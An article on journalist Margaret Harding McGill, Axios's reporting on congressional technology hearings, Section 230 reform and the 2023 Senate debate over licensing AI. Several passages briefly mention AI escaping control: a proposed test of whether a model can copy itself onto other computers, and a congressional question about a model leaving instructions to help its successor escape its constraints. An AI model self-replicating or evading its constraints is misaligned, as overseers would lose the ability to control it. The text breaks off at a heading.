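# Margaret Harding McGill, Axios and the congressional hearings with AI lab leaders

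## McGill's career and who reported the AI hearings

Margaret Harding McGill is an American former journalist who covered technology policy for Politico and then the news site Axios. In November 2022 she left Axios for the public affairs office of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after McGill left journalism. Other reporters, chiefly Maria Curi and Ashley Gold, wrote Axios's reports on that hearing and the later ones with the heads of AI companies.

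McGill covered the period just before the AI hearings, when Congress tried and mostly failed to write rules for an earlier generation of technology companies. The senators who questioned Altman repeatedly brought up that failure, which connects her beat to the hearings even though she did not report on them.

### From the police beat to technology policy

McGill grew up in Michigan and graduated from Michigan State University. In her first job on record, she spent five years covering the Pittsburgh police and other law enforcement agencies in western Pennsylvania for the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, according to *Margaret Harding McGill*, her speaker biography for the 2017 State of the Net internet policy conference, where she moderated a session. She then moved to Washington to write about telecommunications for Law360, a legal news service. By January 2017 she was at Politico Pro, Politico's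 subscription service for people who work in policy.

Telecommunications reporters in Washington largely cover the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the big FCC story in 2017 was net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider must carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. A 2015 FCC order had barred providers from blocking or slowing web content. In November 2017 the commission's Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, announced a plan to repeal the order and set a vote for 14 December. Pai also intended to stop states and cities from adopting similar protections, according to a Reuters report that Fortune published as *The FCC Is Killing Net Neutrality* (2017).

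Ahmed (2019) wrote in *McGill joins Axios as tech reporter*, a notice on the media trade site Talking Biz News, that McGill was the first to report the repeal plans. The site repeated the claim three years later in almost the same words, so the two notices are effectively one source.

McGill won the technology category for medium-sized newsrooms in the 2018 Best in Business contest of the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW) with a Politico article, "The least connected people in America". The article covered the barriers to broadband access on Native American lands. SABEW's *2018 Best in Business contest winners and honorees* lists her as its only contributor. In SABEW's *Technology; Medium*, the judges praised the article's "on-the-ground reporting" and concluded from it that poor federal policy and planning were largely to blame for the gap in access.

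At Politico she also covered mergers and the growing antitrust scrutiny of whether technology companies such as Google and Facebook had used their size to shut out competitors. She moved to Axios in October 2019 and covered the same subjects there for three years. In her last few weeks, her stories ranged from an FCC ban on Chinese telecoms equipment to the Democrats' shrinking plans for Big Tech.

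### NTIA and Carnegie Mellon

On 8 November 2022, Roush (2022) reported in *Axios tech reporter McGill joins government agency* that she had joined NTIA's public affairs office. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, manages the federal government's use of the airwaves, and works to extend internet access, the subject of McGill's prize-winning article. In April 2024, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, announced her appointment as the office's deputy director, along with several other appointments. Davidson (2024), in *Building an NTIA to Meet This Historic Moment*, gave AI systems as an example of the "emerging innovations" for which the agency crafts policy, but did not connect McGill's job with that work.

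The agency published on AI in those years. In 2023 it requested public comment on AI accountability, or how outsiders can check that an AI system is safe and does what its developer claims. In 2024 it published a report on the same subject and another on open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a developer releases them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. A public affairs office deals with the press and the public and does not normally write an agency's policy. No source credits McGill with any part of these documents, and her job title doesn't show what she thought of them.

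She had left by early 2025. In a round-up of job changes on 7 February, Axios (2025) reported that "Margaret McGill" was now director of policy engagement for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The item omits her middle name but mentions both NTIA and Axios, so there is little doubt that it refers to her. No report of a later move has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that she is still in the post because trade newsletters miss some job changes.

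### Who reported the Altman hearing

Axios's website makes it easy to get the authorship wrong. In March 2026, McGill's author page, Axios' *Margaret Harding McGill*, still described her as a technology reporter for Axios who covers "the politics and policy of technology". A reader who saw it alongside the site's AI coverage could reasonably assume that she had written some of that coverage.

However, the most recent of her five latest stories listed on the same page was dated 2 November 2022, six days before the notice of her move to NTIA. None of the five headlines mentioned AI. Web and news searches under her name found nothing later on any subject. The searches could have missed a piece, because search indexes are incomplete and newsletter items often carry only a first name or no name at all, but the results are consistent with everything else on record about where she was working.

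On the afternoon of 16 May 2023, Axios led its policy newsletter with an item on Altman's friendly reception in the Senate, credited to "Maria and Ashley" (Axios, 2023). The same first names appear in the introduction to the second item, a list of AI bills then before Congress. The first names are those of Maria Curi and Ashley Gold. *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy* (Roush, 2023) reported that Axios had hired Curi that February to write for a tech policy newsletter, and Gold had been a technology policy reporter there since July 2020. Gold was also a guest on the next day's edition of the daily podcast Axios Today, whose programme notes listed Altman's testimony first (Axios, 2023).

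Axios published at least two other pieces on the hearing, *OpenAI CEO in "historic" move calls for regulation before Congress* (2023) on the same day and *AI leaders* (2023) the next morning. Curi and Gold may well have written those too, but their newsletter credit does not prove it. McGill was a government press officer by then, so it is implausible that she wrote either.

Curi came to Axios from Bloomberg Law, where she reported on cybersecurity and telecoms, including the FCC. Before that she covered trade policy for the news service Inside U.S. Trade. Roush did not call her McGill's replacement, although the two have similar backgrounds and Axios hired Curi less than four months after McGill left.

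Gold had been McGill's colleague at Axios for more than two years. Before that, Gold had covered technology and digital health for Politico and US news for the BBC, according to *Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter* (Ahmed, 2020). She had also reported on Congress and regulators for The Information, a technology news site, and set up its Washington bureau, according to *Ashley Gold*, her Federation of American Scientists (FAS) biography.

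Curi and Gold were still covering AI three years after the hearing. In mid-2026, their Axios author pages, *Maria Curi* and *Ashley Gold*, listed them as writers of a newsletter called AI+ Government. Talking Biz News' *Mills to cover AI for Axios* lists them on Axios' AI reporting team with Ina Fried, its chief technology correspondent, and Madison Mills. Axios' morning newsletter of 9 June credited the pair with the news that the White House was negotiating a federal law to override state AI laws (Axios, 2026). Lawyers call this preemption, and Pai planned much the same for state net neutrality rules in 2017.

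Andrew Solender, also at Axios, reported in September 2026 that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who had led the Altman hearing, were pressing for a vote on an AI bill.

### What a congressional hearing can and cannot do

In a congressional hearing, the members of a committee question witnesses. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and on what subject. Witnesses normally submit written testimony and read out a short version, and then members take turns asking questions, often for five minutes each. A committee can put witnesses under oath, as the senators did with Altman, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents.

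Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. A release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), called them co-chairs. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University who has long criticised the AI industry's claims.

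A hearing like this puts company executives on the public record, and their answers can be quoted back at them for years. It also gives members of Congress material for drafting bills. Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses to "tell us what rules to implement". A hearing can also seriously damage a company's public image, although this one did not. Curi and Gold wrote for Axios that technology executives usually face hostile questions from both parties. Altman was welcomed, though they warned that this might not last.

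A hearing cannot make law. A bill usually needs a committee's approval, and the leaders of each chamber must give it time on the floor. The House and the Senate must then pass it in identical form, and the president must sign it or both chambers must override a veto. Congress can hold any number of hearings on a subject without a bill clearing the first of these stages.

The day after Altman's testimony, Axios doubted that anything would come of it soon. Even technology bills with natural support in both parties had taken enormous effort to pass, and Congress had never enacted a national privacy law, though much of the industry said it wanted one. The doubts were well founded. Altman said in 2026 that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after his first appearance (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). *AI panic sparks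 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Blumenthal and Hawley were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill more than three years after their hearing.

Members of the minority party also cannot schedule hearings. In August 2026 House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. In the meantime the Democrats sent OpenAI written questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Ignoring such a letter can embarrass a company, but without a subpoena the company has no legal duty to reply.

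### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act came up repeatedly when Congress questioned technology companies, including when it questioned Altman. The provision, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone writes a defamatory review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the reviewer but generally not the site that hosts the review. The law also protects sites that remove posts in good faith, so moderating some content does not make a site liable for everything it leaves up. Exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property claims.

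Social media companies grew under this protection, and the senators at the Altman hearing agreed that it had given them too much latitude. There also seemed to be a consensus that the law should not cover AI, Curi and Gold reported for Axios. The legal argument for excluding AI is that Section 230 applies to information from somebody else, while a chatbot composes its own answers. When it makes up a damaging falsehood about a real person, the victim has no outside author to sue. A company could reply that the user's prompt drew the answer out, or that the model built it from text other people had written.

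Altman told Hawley that people could already sue OpenAI under existing laws and that clearer laws would be good. Curi and Gold doubted that Altman would accept "total legal liability". They also pointed out that Congress had argued with internet companies for years before being asked to deal with AI, and still had not updated the liability rules for those companies.

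## Her reporting on Congress and technology companies, 2021–2022

In early 2021 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and many of them wanted to use that control to regulate technology companies. Axios's newsletters credit McGill with articles on their plans that March, on their main bill about algorithms that October, and, a year later, on how little they had achieved.

### The Pallone interview and the March 2021 hearing

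On 25 March 2021 the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Dorsey of Twitter by video link about misinformation and extremism. McGill interviewed the committee's chairman, Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat. He told her the question was no longer whether to regulate technology companies but how, according to the newsletter Axios (2021) sent the day before the hearing.

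Pallone argued that platforms earn more by promoting outrageous and extremist posts, because these get more clicks and more clicks let platforms sell more advertising. He wanted a law that would at least make it costly to amplify content that leads to violence. In a further comment to McGill, which Axios (2021) used in a story by Kim Hart, he blamed online disinformation and extremism for the attack on the US Capitol that January.

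Facebook denied having any financial interest in ignoring misinformation. In an op-ed that McGill quoted, the company said it had taken many steps against misinformation "at the expense of user growth and engagement". This doesn't fully answer Pallone, because a company can give up some growth and engagement by removing the worst posts and still rank the rest by how many clicks they attract.

McGill told readers to expect "a lot of political posturing" from the lawmakers and predicted that the real negotiating would happen behind the scenes. She expected the Democrats' bill to focus on Section 230, and the executives to reply that broad changes would hurt small companies at least as much as large ones. Zuckerberg proposed making Section 230's protection depend on whether a company followed best practices for handling illegal content.

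Two days before the Pallone story, McGill and Jonathan Swan had reported on an interview with David Cicilline, the Democrat who ran the House antitrust panel. Axios (2021) reported that Cicilline planned ten or more small antitrust bills instead of one big one, because he thought the companies' lobbyists would struggle to fight them all at once. He also argued that a platform could fairly be held legally liable for amplifying a user's post, because how widely to spread it is the platform's own business decision.

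The companies were preparing too. McGill reported in the same newsletter that Apple, Amazon and Reddit had recently hired people from free-market groups, as fewer and fewer Republicans opposed regulation on principle.

### Frances Haugen's testimony

On 5 October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, testified to a Senate consumer protection subcommittee. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, who would also chair the Altman hearing 19 months later. Axios' *4 takeaways from the Facebook whistleblower hearing* (2021) credits McGill with reporting Haugen's call for new laws. It refers readers to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower urges Congress to move against the company* (2021), which opens with that call and is presumably McGill's report.

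Haugen said that Facebook knew its algorithms could lead teenagers to pro-anorexia content, and that the company would not change unless Congress forced it to. She asked for more transparency and an effective oversight agency. She also wanted Facebook to slow the spread of misinformation, for instance by making users open a link before sharing it.

Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. It rejected her account of many issues, but agreed that the internet needed standard rules and that it was "time for Congress to act". Blumenthal told reporters that the support from both parties "augurs well for actually getting across the finish line", but his own bill on the subject was still not law five years later.

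### The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act

Nine days after Haugen testified, Pallone and three other senior Democrats on his committee announced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. Axios' *House Democrats target algorithms in liability shield bill* (2021) reported that they had promised at the March hearing to act against technology companies. Haugen had recommended similar changes to Section 230, according to The Hill's *House Democrats announce bill to rein in tech algorithms*.

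McGill's Axios article on the bill, *Congress vs. "the algorithm"*, is the closest she is known to have come to covering AI regulation. Axios (2021) ran a shorter version in its 15 October newsletter and named her as the reporter. Platforms use machine learning to choose what each user sees, but AI comes up only once in the article, in a quotation.

The bill set a test for when a platform would lose its Section 230 protection. A court would first ask whether the platform had made a personalised recommendation, meaning that it had made a post more prominent using an algorithm that relied on information about the individual user.

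The court would then consider the platform's state of mind. McGill summarised this part as knowing or reckless use of such an algorithm. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021), also covers a platform that "should have known". The platform only had to know that it was making a personalised recommendation, not that the post was dangerous. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals*, objected that any service that personalises its recommendations necessarily knows it is doing so. He was right about the wording, so this step would have excluded almost no platforms.

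Finally, the recommendation must have "materially contributed" to a physical or severe emotional injury.

The bill would have exempted search results and the infrastructure that other sites run on, such as web hosting. It would also have exempted platforms that had 5 million or fewer monthly users in at least three of the previous 12 months.

Suppose a video app has 20 million users a month. A 16-year-old has watched a lot of stunt videos, so the app's algorithm puts a stranger's video of a roof jump at the top of his feed. He copies the jump and breaks his back. Under the bill, the app would have no Section 230 protection if he sued. The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the rest the same.

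| Changed fact | Does the app keep its protection? |
|---|---|
| Every user sees the same list of most-watched videos | Yes, because the ranking uses no information about him |
| He finds the video by searching for roof jumps | Yes, because search results are exempt |
| The app has 4 million users a month | Yes, because it is under the size limit |
| A friend sends him the link | Yes, because the app recommended nothing |
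| He doesn't jump, and the video upsets him for an afternoon | Yes, because the distress is not severe |
| Nobody at the company knew the video was dangerous | No, because the company knew it was personalising his feed |

Even without the protection, the app might win the case. The teenager would still have to prove a legal claim such as negligence, and as Goldman pointed out, plenty of behaviour that causes severe distress isn't grounds for a lawsuit. But Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it lets judges throw out cases early. Without it, a company has to hand over documents and pay lawyers for much longer, even if it wins.

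The bill also covered far more than extremism and eating disorders. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, gave the example of YouTube recommending a defamatory video. Defamation often causes severe emotional injury, so YouTube could have been liable for damages.

### The argument over the bill

Jan Schakowsky, one of the sponsors, told McGill that platforms had recommended to teenagers accounts that encouraged eating disorders, and that the bill would stop the platforms from claiming immunity in court. Most of the other people in the article thought the bill would backfire or do little.

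Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the bill well-intentioned but "a total mess". Greer argued that platforms would still choose what users see, but would avoid risk by favouring bland corporate content approved by their lawyers. Dane Snowden, president of the Internet Association, a trade group for technology companies, predicted that the companies would hire "fewer engineers" and "more lawyers". The group's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* added that companies also use algorithms to protect users from harmful content, and that the threat of lawsuits could disrupt those systems. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but they could not moderate billions of posts by hand.

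Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, doubted that the bill would reduce harm even if it worked as planned. She thought companies would switch from targeting individuals to targeting groups. She considered an algorithm that picks content for teenage girls, or for white supremacists, at least as worrying as a personalised one.

On the other side, Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told McGill that doing nothing was "not tenable" and that the bill could push large platforms to avoid amplifying harmful content. Roddy Lindsay, a former Facebook data scientist, expected companies to weigh the profit from engagement-driven algorithms against the new legal risk. He hoped some would give users control of their own feeds, which he described as a shift "away from AI control".

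The bill's wording is a problem for Lindsay's argument. Goldman noted that a list of someone's friends is information specific to that person, so a feed showing only friends' posts would count as personalised. A platform could therefore have faced a lawsuit over a feed of accounts the user had carefully chosen to follow, which was the sort of feed Lindsay wanted to encourage. The broad definition may also have closed the loophole that worried Franks, because a platform that targets teenage girls has to know each user's age and sex.

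Greer's prediction is more plausible. A platform can't tell in advance which of its users' posts will contribute to an injury, so the easiest response is to restrict anything that looks risky. The prediction was never tested because the bill never left committee. It had four sponsors, all Democrats, and went no further than the subcommittee that received it on 18 October 2021, according to LegiScan's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021). A House panel discussed it on 1 December, when one witness, Lyons (2021), argued that personalised algorithms greatly benefit both speakers and listeners.

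The idea came back in November 2025 as the Algorithm Accountability Act. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) describes a duty to take reasonable care to prevent recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable bodily injury or death. This version addresses two of Goldman's complaints by dropping emotional injury and making liability depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. The bill was not law in February 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI legislation, recorded its text in *S3193 Algorithm Accountability Act 2025* (2025).

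Platforms have started to lose in court even without such a law. In March 2026 a jury found Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube negligent over social media addiction, according to Senate testimony by the law professor Mary Graw Leary (2026). The jurors had seen internal documents showing that executives knew about harm to children. New Mexico has also won a verdict against Meta. Schakowsky was therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that companies could always plead immunity, at least in lawsuits of this kind.

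### The October 2022 tally

On 14 October 2022, in one of her last articles for Axios, McGill reported that after nearly two years in control, the Democrats had "little to show for it" (Axios newsletter, 2022).

Antitrust bills had advanced furthest. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a package aimed at Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved similar measures in 2022. The most ambitious bills never got a floor vote. The House had also voted to raise the fees for large mergers and spend the money on antitrust enforcement.

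McGill had covered the companies' side of this fight a year earlier. Axios (2021) reported that Amazon had warned that some of the bills could endanger the independent sellers on its site. An adviser to those sellers doubted that Amazon would give up a business that made up 60% of its sales. The article also covered a letter in which House Judiciary leaders asked whether Amazon executives, including Jeff Bezos, had misled Congress in their testimony, which Amazon denied. Bezos had testified at an antitrust hearing in July 2020, but Axios's newsletter reports on that hearing name Ashley Gold, not McGill.

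The leaders of both parties on Pallone's committee had written a privacy bill that would require companies to collect less personal data. It passed the committee in July 2022. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, was reluctant to take the bill further because it might weaken the privacy law in California, her home state.

Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act after Haugen's revelations. The bill would have required platforms to prevent and reduce specific harms, such as the promotion of suicide and eating disorders. A Senate committee approved it in July 2022, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the House.

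Congress approved a $280 billion package for chipmaking and science, and $65 billion for faster and cheaper internet access.

McGill gave two main reasons for the failures. First, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. The Senate was split 50–50, so the Democrats needed ten Republicans, who generally wanted lighter rules. Second, Congress had spent most of its time on Covid, the economy and a large climate, health and tax package. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who sponsored one of the antitrust bills, blamed the companies, which she said would "stop at nothing" to keep their market power.

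The Senate's 60-vote threshold is a good explanation for why the antitrust bills stalled. It is a weaker one for the privacy bill, which stalled in the House, where a simple majority is enough, because a Democrat objected to its preemption of state laws.

### What became of the bills

A spending law in December 2022 included the merger fees. The larger antitrust bills and the privacy and children's safety bills expired when that Congress ended, as unpassed bills do at the end of every two-year Congress.

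Preemption is still holding up a federal privacy law. In June 2026 a House subcommittee discussed the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would override the privacy laws 22 states now have. Pallone, by then in the minority, called the override "sweeping" and complained that Californians would lose their right to have all data brokers delete their data in one step, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A privacy campaigner told the panel that the bill's limits on data collection were weaker than those in earlier bipartisan bills.

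The Kids Online Safety Act has come closer to becoming law. The Senate passed a version by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own KIDS Act by 267 to 117, after Pallone and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed on a compromise. McGill had forecast much the same sort of private bargaining in 2021. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House bill requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms, while the Senate bill would impose a stricter duty of care. Pallone defended the deal by saying that states could still pass tougher laws. Free speech groups opposed it, saying it gave the government too much power over how websites work.

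The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House had offered to back the Senate's bill if Congress would block state AI laws.

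No report of a full Senate vote had appeared by mid-November. Senators were then trying to add other online safety measures to the annual defence bill before the session ended, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). One measure, from Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It is much narrower than Pallone's algorithms bill, and liability would depend on a platform's state of mind about the abuse itself.

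## The 2023 case for licensing AI, and the objections

The algorithms bill that McGill covered in 2021 would have let people sue a platform after it hurt them. At the hearing of 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked for a government agency that would check the most powerful AI systems in advance and could refuse or withdraw a licence, which was stricter, at least on paper. Senators from both parties took up the idea that summer, and it became the centre of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the outline for an AI law that the two senators published in September.

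### What the three witnesses wanted

Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had written the words. He said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

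Altman set out his plan most clearly when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Under new safety standards, a model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one checking whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company's word.

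The plan covered a narrow range of systems. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that a rule about labelling AI-generated images didn't need a licensing scheme. Altman said he wanted licences for systems that might come later, on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that June, Altman (2023) supported licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, would presumably not have needed a licence.

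Altman (2023) was looser still in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration only requires a company to tell the government about a model, while licensing requires it to wait for permission.

Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) argued that a wrench can help build a desk or an airplane, but the rules for those products don't depend on the wrench. Under her proposal, a company using AI for something risky, such as decisions on credit or jobs, would have to assess the system's effects and test it for bias. Existing agencies would enforce the rules in their own fields.

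Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Her objection is a good one for general-purpose models, whose developers can't list all the uses in advance. It is much weaker for a system built for a single purpose, such as ranking loan applications.

Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs. Before releasing a system to roughly 100 million people, a developer would have to show outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. He also asked for public funding for research on making AI trustworthy. Because the review requirement depended on the number of users, even a fairly weak system would need one if enough people were going to use it.

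Josh Hawley preferred lawsuits to any of this, and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company responsible. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as when somebody spreads misinformation in bulk but no single piece does much damage. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. That is true when a company has a lot to lose and a victim can trace the injury to it. The threat is less useful against the dangers Altman wanted to test for, since a court can't undo the release of a model that has already copied itself across the internet.

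Hawley also asked about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he rejected a "calendar-clock pause", because it was unclear what would happen when the six months ran out. He wanted developers to stop if a model failed a safety standard. Marcus said he was mainly worried about mass release and didn't think a pause was realistic.

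### How Axios reported the hearing

In the Axios newsletter report *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023), Maria Curi and Ashley Gold listed six themes, starting with the senators' regret about social media, and gave each a "reality check". Under data privacy, they wrote that AI companies were asking for smart regulation while "moving as fast as they can". Under licensing, they warned that a new agency might struggle to get staff and funding, as existing agencies did.

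They also wrote that the hearing had made the differences between OpenAI and IBM "crystal clear". This fairly described the exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power stations, which need a licence. Altman agreed with him, while Montgomery said that she didn't think a new agency was necessary and that only some AI tools should "potentially" need licences. Graham found this hard to believe. But when Senator Cory Booker later asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency to monitor AI, she answered "Oh, absolutely." The companies still disagreed about where to start, but IBM had not ruled out a new regulator.

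The article Axios published the next morning described the industry's leaders as "practically begging" for regulation they might not get. It noted how early the request came. Technology companies had asked for rules before, on privacy for example, but usually after their products had caused public anger.

The article made Kennedy sound keener on regulation than he was. It quoted him as asking the witnesses to "tell us what rules to implement", but in the official transcript he asked "what, if any, rules we ought to implement". He had just suggested that Congress might damage the technology by rushing to regulate it without understanding it. The article also reported that all three witnesses saw a need for international bodies to set standards. In the transcript, only Altman and Marcus argued for this.

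### The July hearing

The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), Curi's preview for Axios, introduced Anthropic as a company known for releasing its products slowly and carefully.

In his opening remarks at the July hearing, Blumenthal said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript (2024). He wanted the agency to fund research into countermeasures as well as make rules. He welcomed the eight voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He listed licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas he saw the parties agreeing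 on.

Amodei warned the senators that AI could supply knowledge people lack for making biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, which has limited the number of people able to make one. Blumenthal told the hearing that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in about two years.

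This is a stronger argument for checks before release than anything said at the May hearing. If a model teaches someone to make a pathogen, suing the developer afterwards is no remedy. But the argument doesn't show that the checks must involve a licence. Congress could require tests and punish any company that skipped them.

Bengio called for licences that carried duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm and to allow independent audits, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) was concerned that people would have to keep power "forever" over machines that would eventually become more powerful than they are.

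Hawley remained more interested in the courts and corporate power. He dreaded a world in which "one or two or three corporations" controlled AI. A few weeks earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for AI law and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The document, from Blumenthal's office, has five parts.

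Under the licensing proposal, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting serious incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

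The licensing part combines Altman's concern about powerful models with IBM's concern about risky uses, and it goes further than either wanted. The table applies the four plans to three invented systems.

| System | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model far beyond GPT-4 that could help to design a virus | Licence | Disclosure only, until someone puts it to a high-risk use | Safety review before wide release | Licence |
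| A new chatbot about as capable as GPT-4, for 100 million people | No licence | Users must know that it is an AI | Safety review before release | Licence |
| A small model that screens job applicants | No licence | Impact assessment | No review, unless very many people will use it | Licence, if hiring counts as high-risk |

The oversight body and private citizens could both sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other legally recognised harms. Section 230 would not apply to AI. Congress would also directly ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

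This part gave Hawley the lawsuits he wanted. IBM's position on such lawsuits had shifted. At the May hearing, Blumenthal suggested to Montgomery that the duty of care she favoured fitted with a private right to sue, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, Montgomery (2023) told the committee in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that IBM wanted enforcement through agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She also asked for federal preemption of similar state laws.

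The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. Altman and Graham had both worried in May about China, which an American licensing agency could not regulate. Export limits might slow foreign developers but would not make them test their models.

The transparency provisions would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI. Companies would have to label deepfakes with watermarks or other technical markers, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. All three May witnesses had asked for more openness, so these provisions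 were probably the least controversial.

**Consumers and children.** A company using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, especially when a decision went against them. Someone refused a loan, for example, could ask for a human to review the case. People would also control how AI systems use their personal data, and there would be "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, though the document does not specify them.

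The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* urged Congress to put the licensing proposal into law. The group also wanted developers to be liable for harm from their systems.

### The September hearing

The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September with Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was to hold the first of his own AI forums the next day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

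Smith (2023) told the senators in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* that legislation had a "critical role" in making oversight of AI effective. He supported licences for advanced models and high-risk uses. His employer, Microsoft, was OpenAI's main investor, so his support did not show that the rest of the industry agreed.

Dally was more sceptical. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and argued that no country or company could control access to the technology, because models are easy to move and people can train them anywhere. Nvidia had an interest in the question, since the framework proposed limits on exports of AI hardware. But he had identified a real gap, because a licence binds only the developers that a government can reach.

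Hartzog took the opposite position. In *Testimony of Woodrow Hartzog* (2023), he said he had studied how the unregulated collection of personal data had "fueled high-risk uses" of AI. He warned that transparency, bias testing and ethical principles would be half measures if Congress went no further.

### Would licences protect the leading companies?

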